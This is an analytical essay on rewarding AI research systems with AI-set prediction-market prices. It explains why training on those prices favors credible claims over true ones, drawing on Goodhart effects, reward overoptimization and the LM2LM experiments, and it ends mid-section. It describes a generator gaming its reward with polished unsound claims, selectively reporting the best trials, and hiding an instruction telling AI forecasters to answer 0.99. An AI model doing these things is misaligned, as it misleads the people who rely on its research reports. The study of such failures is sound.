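# Using AI-set prediction market prices to reward AI research systems: how the reward can favor credible claims over true ones

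## How an AI-set price for a research claim becomes a reward

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The simplest contract pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the event a 70% chance expects to gain by buying below 0.70 or selling above it, so the market price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Researchers have run such markets on scientific findings, with contracts that pay if a second team repeats a study on new data and gets the same result.

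Language models can now take the place of the human traders. Given a claim and the evidence for it, they return a probability within seconds, which can serve as the claim's price. Language models also drive research systems that propose an experiment, write the code, run it and report the result as a claim. A laboratory with both could use the price of each claim as a reward for the system that wrote it, and so train that system to write claims with higher prices. The laboratory wants true claims, but this reward favors claims that the forecasting models rate as likely to be true.

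### The loop

Suppose a laboratory wants to lower a small language model's error, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. An AI research system proposes raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) more slowly at the start of training, and claims that this lowers the error.

1. The research system, or claim generator, writes the claim and its evidence: the change to the code, a plot from a short trial run, a paragraph on why the change should help.
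2. Five AI forecasters, or pricing models, read all of this and give probabilities that the claim will hold: 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78.
3. A fixed rule turns the five numbers into one price. The plain average is 0.65.
4. The training code records 0.65 as the reward for the claim.
5. After many such claims, the code updates the generator so that claims with high rewards become more likely.
6. Weeks later, or never, somebody trains the model several times with and without the change and compares the errors. This event is the claim's resolution.

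Nothing in the first five steps depends on the sixth.

Someone also has to set the rule for resolving a claim beforehand, since "lowers the error" could mean in one run or on average over ten. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) collects 39 published claims from the social and behavioral sciences that human teams tested against criteria they had registered before looking at new data. The criteria typically required a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met the criteria and 19 did not.

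The fifth step is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model by trial and reward. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same task, the code scores each one, and an update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. With the price as the reward, this raises the average price of the generator's claims. The laboratory cares about the truth rate, the share of the claims that would resolve as true if somebody tested them all. The overpricing gap is the average price minus the truth rate. If a hundred claims have an average price of 0.80 and 70 of them are true, the gap is 0.10.

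A laboratory can also use selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. For example, it can have the generator write sixteen claims and keep the two with the highest prices. Like training, selection favors claims with high prices.

Both uses are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks something well tends to track it less well once people or training algorithms optimize for the measure itself.

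An AI-set price is attractive as a reward because it is fast. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that can propose more experiments than they can run. The 2,653 experiments in its collection took 171,862 hours on H100 processors, about 65 hours each, and the 149 that trained a model to write code by reinforcement learning took about 407 hours each. A training method that needs thousands of rewards can't easily wait for experiments that need this much computing. Replications in the social sciences may need new participants and can take far longer. The slower alternative is to reward only outcomes, perhaps by testing a random share of the claims.

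### How forecasters earn their score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.65 scores (0.65 − 1)², or 0.12, if the claim turns out true and 0.42 if it turns out false. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, which is why 0.25 is often used as a baseline.

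The score rewards honesty. If a claim's real chance of being true is q and the forecaster answers p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the one before it vanishes only at p = q, so a pricing model trained on resolved claims is rewarded for answering q. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a training environment built on this idea, in which forecasting agents earn rewards from real outcomes. It also describes an earlier project that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved events from Polymarket, a commercial prediction market, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The claim generator, by contrast, receives p itself as its reward, which keeps growing up to 1 whatever the value of q.

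A good Brier score depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means, for example, that about 80% of claims priced at 0.8 resolve as true. Discrimination means that true claims get higher prices than false ones. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) gives the example of forecasting 0.30 for every study when 30% of studies replicate. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell one study from another. If it were used as the reward, every claim would get the same reward and the generator would have nothing to learn from.

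Calibration is always relative to some set of claims. Prices that match how often the claims in last year's published papers are true may be far off for the claims a generator writes next month.

### From several probabilities to one price

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the pricing models. It gives each model equal weight, whatever its record, so one badly biased model shifts every price.

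The other way is to let the models trade. With five traders there may be nobody on the other side of a deal, so such markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers both contracts at a price computed from what it has already sold. The standard formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let Y and N be the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold so far, and let b be a constant that sets how much money it takes to move the price. The program keeps a running total

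C = b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of a Yes contract at any moment is e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

With b = 100, a fresh market on the learning-rate claim opens at a price of 0.50. A pricing model that estimates a 0.60 probability that the claim is true buys 40.5 Yes contracts, which raises the price to 0.60. It pays 22.3 for them, or about 0.55 each. If the claim resolves as true, the contracts pay 40.5 and the model gains 18.2. If the claim is false, the model loses 22.3. By its own estimate, it gains 2.0 on average. Raising the price to 0.70 would take another 44.2 contracts, which would cost 28.8 but be worth only 26.5 by the same estimate, so the model stops at 0.60.

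According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a trader who is indifferent to risk and considers only the current round will trade until the price equals its own belief. If the price is above 0.45 and the next model believes 0.45, it buys No contracts until the price falls to 0.45. If traders have enough money and don't learn from one another, the closing price is just the last trader's belief. A market can combine the beliefs of several traders because they can learn from the price, and because their budgets are limited and depend on past success. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market of ten language-model agents in which each starts with $100 and carries its winnings or losses across 50 questions, so accurate agents come to move prices more than inaccurate ones.

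That second effect requires some claims to resolve. If none ever do, no trader gains by being right or loses by being wrong, and the market has no track record for weighting traders. The laboratory also has to cover the market maker's losses, which can reach b · ln 2 on each claim (69 in the example). This subsidy pays traders for good information. The claim generator receives only one number, as it would from an average.

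### How accurate the prices are before anyone optimizes against them

The test closest in form to the loop is very small. In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi took 35 claims about research methods that an autonomous research agent had written in April 2026. Five copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each claim with its evidence and gave a probability. The copies differed only in their instructions, which gave each a different persona: a skeptic, an optimist, a methodologist, a domain expert, and one that started from a base rate of 60% and adjusted. Takagi used the mean of the five probabilities in place of a market price. There was no trading, nobody could lose money, and no generator trained on the result. The run cost less than half a dollar.

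Only 17 of the 35 claims had a usable label. Some had a settled status, such as "verified" or "killed". For claims still open, Takagi used the confidence of the agent that had written them, labeling a claim true if the confidence was 0.7 or more and false if it was under 0.5, and excluding the rest. The write-up acknowledges that this is circular.

On those 17 claims, the mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.177, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The persona with the base rate did best, at 0.145. The skeptic scored 0.289, which is worse than the constant forecast, although the write-up says that all five personas beat it. The constant 0.5 is also a weak baseline for these claims, because most of them counted as true. Takagi's calibration table lists 18 claims (one more than the stated total), 13 of them true, and always forecasting that proportion, 0.72, would have scored 0.20.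 The mean forecast beat that by about 0.02, which could easily be luck on so few claims.

The test also flagged one "surprising" claim, priced at 0.28 and counted as true. It came from an audit arguing that an earlier finding did not survive proper significance tests. Takagi treats a low price on a true claim as the mark of a novel result. That may be the case here, but the claim was labeled "true" because the author agent's confidence in it was high enough, at 0.78, with no outside check. It could equally be a claim that a confident author believed and five forecasters had good reason to doubt.

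Larger studies compare models' forecasts with the results of real experiments. None of them is a market, and most ask for a score or a winner rather than a probability, but they show how well models that set prices could predict results. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the learning-rate example. The researchers had language models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight old Kaggle competitions (public contests in machine learning), ran each change once, and kept 269 for analysis. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it in a plausible way. Five current models then read each idea with its code and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and the weakest, Kimi K3, for 69%. Roughly 43% of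 the ideas raised the score, so a forecaster that always answered "worse" would have been right a little over half of the time.

The models predicted the direction of a change better than its size. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49), and all five models predicted smaller changes than occurred. Accuracy also varied widely by task. For GPT-6 Astra, R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another. The predictions are still useful for choosing which ideas to run. Under a simple Gaussian model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first delivers about 70% of the gain of the best idea. They found no sign that models favor their own ideas, which matters if the same model family both generates ideas and prices them.

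Language models predict which changes will work much better when they can read records of past experiments. Wang and colleagues measured how well a model's ranking of untried changes matched the real ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Across five research settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 with no past results to read and 0.77 with results from the same setting. When the language model had no records, a crude statistical method that looked up the most similar past experiments did better than it in four of the five settings. *TasteVal* (2026) scored predictions about experiments that AI systems and people had proposed. It found that models have closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the last score will repeat) and the error that no forecaster could avoid.

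Training a model to forecast research results also works, though not equally well in every field. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed models pairs of published ideas and asked which had done better on a given benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right winner with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. On 869 test pairs from language processing, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on past results scored 77.1%, and GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, no model scored above 49%.

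Machines have a weaker record than people at predicting whether research claims will replicate. The SCORE program, a project of the American defense research agency DARPA, found that 49% of 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences replicated. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, while none of three automated methods, including a market of trading bots, was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that developers built the three systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but did not separate claims that replicate from those that do not, so a reward based on their output would favor claims that look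 sound to experts.

The Center for Open Science then opened a public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), with replication outcomes that nobody had yet published. Teams could use any automated method and received each claim's text, details of the article and the main statistics. The table below shows the results of the three rounds, from the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The last column is the replication rate among the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts minus the rate among the fifth with the lowest.

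| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Share that replicated | Top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 46% | 32 points |

Before the second round, teams received the first round's outcomes as training data. The third round drew its claims from health research, where fewer replicated, and the forecasts were too high. Claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. The sample was only 41 claims, and the Center for Open Science warns against firm conclusions. Still, errors at the top of the range matter because selection picks the claims with the highest forecasts. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* states that automated forecasts would need a Brier score consistently below 0.20 to become a workable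 way to evaluate research.

GPT-4 has predicted the results of survey experiments very well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real ones, as good as human forecasters or better. Simulating a survey answer is close to what a language model learned from text, but predicting the effect of a learning-rate schedule may not be.

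*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on markets in which AI agents actually traded. The agents were simple trading programs, not language models. Each looked at 41 features of a paper and bought contracts under the logarithmic rule, after training on 402 earlier replications. On 30 new claims, every closing price fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted replication each time, and 17 of the 30 claims replicated. The published prices give a Brier score of 0.249, about the same as constant guessing, and an overpricing gap of 0.10. The average price was 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that did not. With human traders in the same markets, the Brier score fell only to 0.246. A generator trained on these prices would have learned almost nothing about which claims are true,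 though it might well have learned which of the 41 features raise the price.

Mule and colleagues suggest using predictors like theirs as reward models for AI research agents, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training forecasters with both market prices and real outcomes as rewards. No developer appears to have reported training a research system on market prices. The closest experiments replace the market with an AI reviewer or with a single predicting model, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does with its method LM2LM.

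## Why training on an accurate price can make it inaccurate

The price of a claim has two parts:

price = probability that the claim is true + error.

A claim's price equals the rate at which claims produced in the same way turn out true, plus an error. If the price is 0.65 and such claims turn out true half of the time, the error is 0.15. Averaged over all of a generator's claims, the rate is its truth rate and the error is its overpricing gap. A generator can raise its average reward by increasing either one, and equal increases add the same reward.

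If the prices are calibrated, the errors cancel out at every price, so it is mostly safe for a laboratory to favor claims with high prices when it picks among claims that already exist. This reasoning is wrong for training, because training changes the claims that the generator writes.

### Picking the highest score

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the overstatement is about two standard deviations, according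 to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real options differ in value, so the highest score usually reflects both merit and luck. Suppose a generator writes 100 claims with normally distributed quality (mean 0, variance 1), and a reviewer scores each one with an independent normal error, also of variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 3.5. Because quality and error have equal variance, quality makes up half of any given score on average, so the true quality of the top-scoring claim averages only about 1.8.

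Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with what one expected beforehand. With a prior mean of zero, this means multiplying each score by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which is ½ here. The winner's adjusted score averages 1.8, which is correct. If some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can also change the winner. A score of 3.0 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0.

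The adjustment doesn't recover the quality lost to noise. The best of the 100 claims has an average quality of 2.5, while the reviewer's favorite averages 1.8 with or without the adjustment.

### What a calibrated price already corrects

The reviewer's raw scores are right on average among claims of the same true quality, while calibrated prices are right on average among claims with the same price. Someone choosing between claims sees their prices but not their true quality, so only calibration helps with the choice. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning".

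Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 independent claims with calibrated prices and keeps the 20 with the highest prices, all of them 0.90. On average, 18 of the 20 will be true. Selecting them from a larger set doesn't change this, because calibration means that 90% of claims priced at 0.90 are true. The optimizer's curse therefore doesn't apply, and the overpricing gap is zero.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a more general version in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They consider a score equal to an answer's expected true value given all the data collected so far. If a method chooses answers using only that data, the chosen answers' true value will, on average, equal their score. In the paper's model, this holds however hard the method optimizes.

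The result depends on the choice carrying no further information about the truth, and even simple selection can break this condition. Suppose that half of a generator's claims are true, and that the price of a claim depends partly on its wording. A true claim gets a price of 0.80 in 80% of wordings and 0.20 in the rest. A false claim gets 0.80 in 20% of wordings and 0.20 in the rest. For any single wording, the prices are perfectly calibrated. Now the generator writes each claim in sixteen independent wordings and keeps the one with the highest price. A false claim gets at least one price of 0.80 with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. Nearly every claim ends up at 0.80, and about half of them are true. The optimizer's curse returns here because the generator is choosing among sixteen wordings of one claim rather than sixteen different claims.

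Calibration is also hardest to check at the top of the price range, where selection happens. A few hundred resolved claims can show whether prices near 0.80 are about right, but they include few, if any, claims like the highest-priced one out of 10,000.

The correction also depends on how much the claims vary in quality. In the example of the 100 claims, that spread gave the factor of ½. If the generator later writes claims of more uniform quality, with a variance of 0.25, and the reviewer is as accurate as before, the right factor is 0.2. The best of 100 scores now averages 2.8, which the old factor adjusts to 1.4, but the winner's true quality averages only 0.56.

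### How training changes the claims

Suppose a generator writes a thousand claims, and the pricing models give 100 of them a price of 0.80. Of these, 90 are sound: the evidence supports the claim, and 88% of such claims are true. The other 10 are polished but unsound. They have clean plots, careful wording and a long list of checks, but only 8% are true. The truth rate of the whole group is

0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.80,

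so the price is correct. The pricing models can't tell the two types apart. They underprice each sound claim by 0.08 and overprice each polished one by 0.72, and in these proportions the errors cancel.

The other 900 claims are plain reports of weak results. They have a price of 0.30, and 30% of them are true.

Training on the price now favors polish, even though polished and sound claims earn the same reward, because each update compares several answers to the same task. When the generator has found a real effect, a sound report already earns 0.80, and polish adds nothing. When it has found little, a plain report earns 0.30 and a polished one earns 0.80, so the update makes polished claims more likely. A polished report is less often true than a plain one because it claims more.

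After some training, 125 of the weak reports have become polished claims:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims priced at 0.80 | 90 | 90 |
| Polished claims priced at 0.80 | 10 | 135 |
| Weak claims priced at 0.30 | 900 | 775 |
| Truth rate of claims priced at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average price of all claims | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Truth rate of all claims | 0.35 | 0.32 |

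Polished claims now make up 60% of those priced at 0.80. The truth rate of all claims at that price has halved to 0.40, yet the average reward has risen. Their Brier score has gone from 0.16 to 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 baseline. The pricing models haven't changed. They learned which claims to price at 0.80 from the output of an earlier generator.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Aouad and colleagues. The trained generator writes a polished claim when it has failed to find a real effect, so its choice to write one is evidence about whether the claim is true, and the price doesn't account for that evidence.

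The laboratory could update the pricing models by testing some of the current claims and giving the models the outcomes. If the models still can't tell sound claims from polished ones, the correct price for both is 0.40. That removes the overpricing on average, but sound claims with a truth rate of 0.88 now earn 0.40, hardly more than a plain report of a weak result. The reward for good work recovers only if the models learn to distinguish the two types.

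The numbers in this example are invented, although the LM2LM experiments measured a gap between predicted and real success in an actual research loop.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

Regressional effects come from noise, as in the optimizer's curse. If a research system tries 100 learning-rate schedules in short runs, the one with the largest improvement probably also had a lucky random seed. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect can't be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both are right in a sense, because Bayes' rule corrects the overestimate of the improvement, but the noise can still make the laboratory miss the best schedule.

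Extremal effects appear when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Suppose that, in the papers the pricing models learned from, claims with eight supporting experiments were true more often than claims with two. A generator then writes claims with sixty experiments, most of them trivial variations. The old data didn't cover claims like these, and a model that extends the trend will set the price too high. The relationship itself can also change. For example, results from short training runs may carry over to runs ten times longer but not to runs a thousand times longer.

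Training can make prices inaccurate through a causal effect, even without extreme values. Careful research teams tend to publish their code and to make true claims, so published code is a sign that a claim is true. If training teaches a generator to attach code to every claim, prices rise, but the false claims are still false, because training added the code without making the research more careful.

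In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. A generator that has learned what its judges respond to might run twenty trials and report only the best, or hide a sentence in an appendix telling AI forecasters to answer 0.99. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version, in which the incentive itself creates the problem, a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

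*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional effects don't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. For AI-set prices, it matters more which kinds of effect can occur despite calibration. A price calibrated on past claims already accounts for regressional effects. The other three kinds can still occur, because in each the current claims differ from the past ones.

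### How the true score rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from chatbot training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model has the same role as an AI-set price, although the experiment involved no market or research claims.

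Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, in separate experiments, by taking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

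To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give that answer than the original was. Two identical models have a KL divergence of 0. Taking the best of n answers gives ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

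best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of the peak under selection, and at about 2.7 times that distance under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the selection curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

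Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers brought less improvement but hardly changed the gap between the proxy score and the gold score.

Independent normal noise in the proxy score can't explain the decline, because answers with a higher proxy score would still have a higher gold score on average, just not by as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal effects. They also rescaled each proxy so that its preferences matched held-out labels as well as possible, and the gold score still fell. Rescaling can't change which answer ranks first, and it is fitted to typical answers, whereas the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers is atypical.

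The paper also gives a formula for refreshing the proxy. If the developers train a new proxy k times, at equal distances along the way, the final gold score rises by βd·log k. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes that α and β stay the same each time. By the same calculation, refreshing does not reduce regressional effects.

Later work has mostly supported the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. That study treated GPT-4's judgments as the truth.

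Aouad and colleagues added the relationship with data that the 2022 experiments had left unclear. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the largest possible gain is proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The measured peaks fit the predicted growth with data closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels), and the pattern survived when the researchers made about a third of the labels wrong. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M itself fit almost as well as growth with its square root. Either way, data brings slowly diminishing returns. Even if every comparison were useful for every question, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the theoretical limit by little more than a third.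 They tested selection and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, and did not train a language model against the proxies.

If AI-set prices behave similarly, a pricing model trained on a few hundred resolved claims can support only a modest amount of optimization, and its accuracy on a test set may not show how much. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey of the field, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a reward model's accuracy in telling good answers from bad may not match how well it works in selection or reinforcement learning. Many reward models also do worse on unfamiliar subjects, levels of difficulty and formats.

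### Whether the errors can make optimization fail completely

In the Gao experiments, the true score rose before it fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when optimization might bring no benefit at all. It models the reward as true value plus error, and the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur.

An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million claims. A generator that learns to produce a claim with such an error once in a thousand raises its average reward by more than 1, while its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006. If it instead produces a claim with an error above a million once in a million, the average still rises by more than 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00001.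 The average reward can become arbitrarily large while the generator stays almost identical to the original and its claims are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, stronger optimization makes the true value grow without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a different argument and also finds that the result depends on the tail of the error distribution. Normally distributed errors weaken the correlation between the measure and the goal only slightly. Errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's make that correlation negative among the highest scores.

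Because a price can't exceed 1, the catastrophic case is ruled out. A generator that gets an extreme price for one claim in a thousand raises its average price by at most 0.001. To get a high average, it needs high prices for most of its claims.

A reward in log-odds has no such limit. The log-odds of a price p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 0.50, 1.4 at 0.80, 4.6 at 0.99 and 13.8 at 0.999999. A developer might prefer log-odds because they reward a price of 0.999 noticeably more than one of 0.99. But suppose one generator's claims are all priced at 0.80, while another gets 0.999999 for one claim in ten and 0.50 for the rest. In log-odds both earn about 1.4 on average, whereas in plain prices the first earns 0.80 and the second 0.55. Log-odds therefore strongly reward a generator for finding the rare claim that makes a pricing model extremely confident, and a single price of exactly 1 would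 earn an infinite reward.

Log-odds have no upper limit, but whether they are heavy-tailed depends on how many claims get prices extremely close to 1, which nobody appears to have measured for AI forecasters. Kwa and colleagues examined two ordinary reward models and found tails that looked mostly light, even after searching for inputs with unusually high rewards. A laboratory that wants to use log-odds can also cap them, for example by treating every price above 0.99 as 0.99.

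The cap prevents a few extreme errors from dominating the reward, but it doesn't protect against polished claims, whose largest error is only 0.72. Training can still make such moderate errors common. Kwa and colleagues make a related point about the Gao results. The reward models they measured had light tails, so they attribute the falling gold score to a dependence between error and true value, with the largest errors tending to occur in bad answers. They give a small example in which such dependence makes optimization fail even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Mediocre answers in the example have noisy scores and very good or very bad ones have exact scores, so the highest scores go to mediocre answers whose errors happened to be large and positive.

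### What a penalty for drift can and can't prevent

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the current generator and the original. The penalty is meant to keep the generator's claims similar to those on which the pricing models were accurate.

With a capped reward, this gives a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(K/2) when the KL divergence is K. This applies to both the average price and the truth rate, so with K = 0.02 neither can move by more than 0.10. But the guarantee soon becomes useless as K grows. Taking the best of 16 claims gives K = 1.8, which raises the limit to 0.96.

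It also applies only to averages over all claims, and a laboratory mostly acts on those with high prices. In the example of the thousand claims, going from 10 polished claims to 135 is a KL divergence of about 0.24 if the generator changes in no other way, which is less than the divergence from picking the best of three claims. The share of all claims that are true falls by only 0.03, but the share among claims priced at 0.80 falls by half.

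In practice the penalty seems mainly to limit how far the model moves from the original. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on that distance, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is useful if the laboratory knows where the gold score peaks, but finding the peak requires testing some of the current claims.

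The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. A generator that learns to run better experiments moves away from the original and is penalized at the same rate as one that learns to polish its write-ups.

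## Experiments that trained research systems on predicted success

If the argument so far is right, a generator trained against a fixed pricing model should improve for a while and then start to exploit the model's errors. The closest tests reward a research system with a single model's prediction of an experiment's result or its judgment of an idea. An early example, CycleResearcher (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), used an AI reviewer's scores to train a model that writes research papers. Two 2026 methods, LM2LM and WMRL, use predicted experimental results instead. Researchers can run those experiments and compare the reward with the real outcome.

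Predictions can be useful without any training. Wang and colleagues gave a language model 16 candidate changes to a training recipe at a time and had it choose three to run. They measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. This shortfall was 58% smaller on average when the model could read records of past experiments in the same setting. In a longer test of eight rounds, such records raised the best gain found by about 16%. Every method in these tests chose from the same supply of candidates, so the candidates couldn't adapt to the predictor's mistakes, as they can in LM2LM.

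### How LM2LM works

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, by Lin and colleagues, describes a way to train a model to propose better recipes for training small language models. The obvious reward is the measured improvement, but measuring it is expensive. In the paper's example, reinforcement learning needs 25,600 proposals, and testing each one takes 45 GPU-hours, so the total would be about 1.15 million GPU-hours, or more than 16 million dollars.

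LM2LM uses three language models. The generator, Qwen3.8-27B, writes proposals and is the only model that LM2LM trains. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, estimates how much each proposal would help. GPT-6 Astra turns a proposal into code when the researchers want to run it.

Each task specifies a family of models, a size, a training budget and a reference recipe. The gain from a proposal is the error under the reference recipe minus the error with the change. Lin and colleagues used 40 tasks for training and held out 10 for testing. Before training began, they ran 100 proposals on the training tasks and put the results in the predictor's prompt. The loop then works as follows:

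1. The generator reads a task and a history of earlier proposals with their outcomes, and writes eight new proposals.
2. The predictor reads the settings that each proposal changes, along with the records of real runs, and predicts the gain.
3. The training code divides the predicted gain by a scale for that task and caps the result at 6 in either direction. It penalizes proposals that can't run or that repeat earlier ones, and adds a small bonus for unusual ones.
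4. An update makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely.
5. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers run 31, 38 and 31 of the current proposals that the predictor rates highest, and add the outcomes to its prompt.

The last item, refreshing the records with new outcomes, brought the total to 200 real runs by step 96. By then, training had used about 24,600 proposals. Adding outcomes to the prompt doesn't require retraining the predictor, and it can greatly improve how well the predictor ranks changes. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one research setting, the weakest model with records ranked changes slightly better than the strongest model without them.

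The training did not penalize the generator for drifting from its original version. Many of the histories also included proposals whose outcomes the predictor had only estimated, so the predictor's errors could affect the generator's inputs as well as its rewards.

Lin and colleagues split the generator's performance into two parts:

average real reward = average predicted reward + average of (real reward − predicted reward).

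They call the second part the prediction bias. It is the overpricing gap with the sign reversed and predicted gains in place of prices. Training increases the predicted reward but uses no information about the bias.

Besides having no traders, this set-up differs from a market in ways that affect how well its results apply to markets. The predictor estimates the size of a gain instead of a probability. Its input is a list of old and new settings, which leaves little room for persuasive writing, but such writing could influence a market that prices written claims. Outcomes also arrive quickly enough for a laboratory to update the predictor several times during training, since the 200 runs took 339 hours in total, or about 1.7 hours each. Replications that take months wouldn't allow this.

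### What happened when the records stayed fixed

To measure the effect of refreshing, the researchers trained a second generator whose predictor kept the same 100 records throughout. For this comparison they trained both generators to step 128 and gave LM2LM a fourth refresh, for 236 real runs in all. At several points, each generator wrote four proposals for each of 60 held-out situations (a task plus a history), and the researchers ran the proposals. These situations all involved autoregressive models, the usual kind, which produce text one token at a time.

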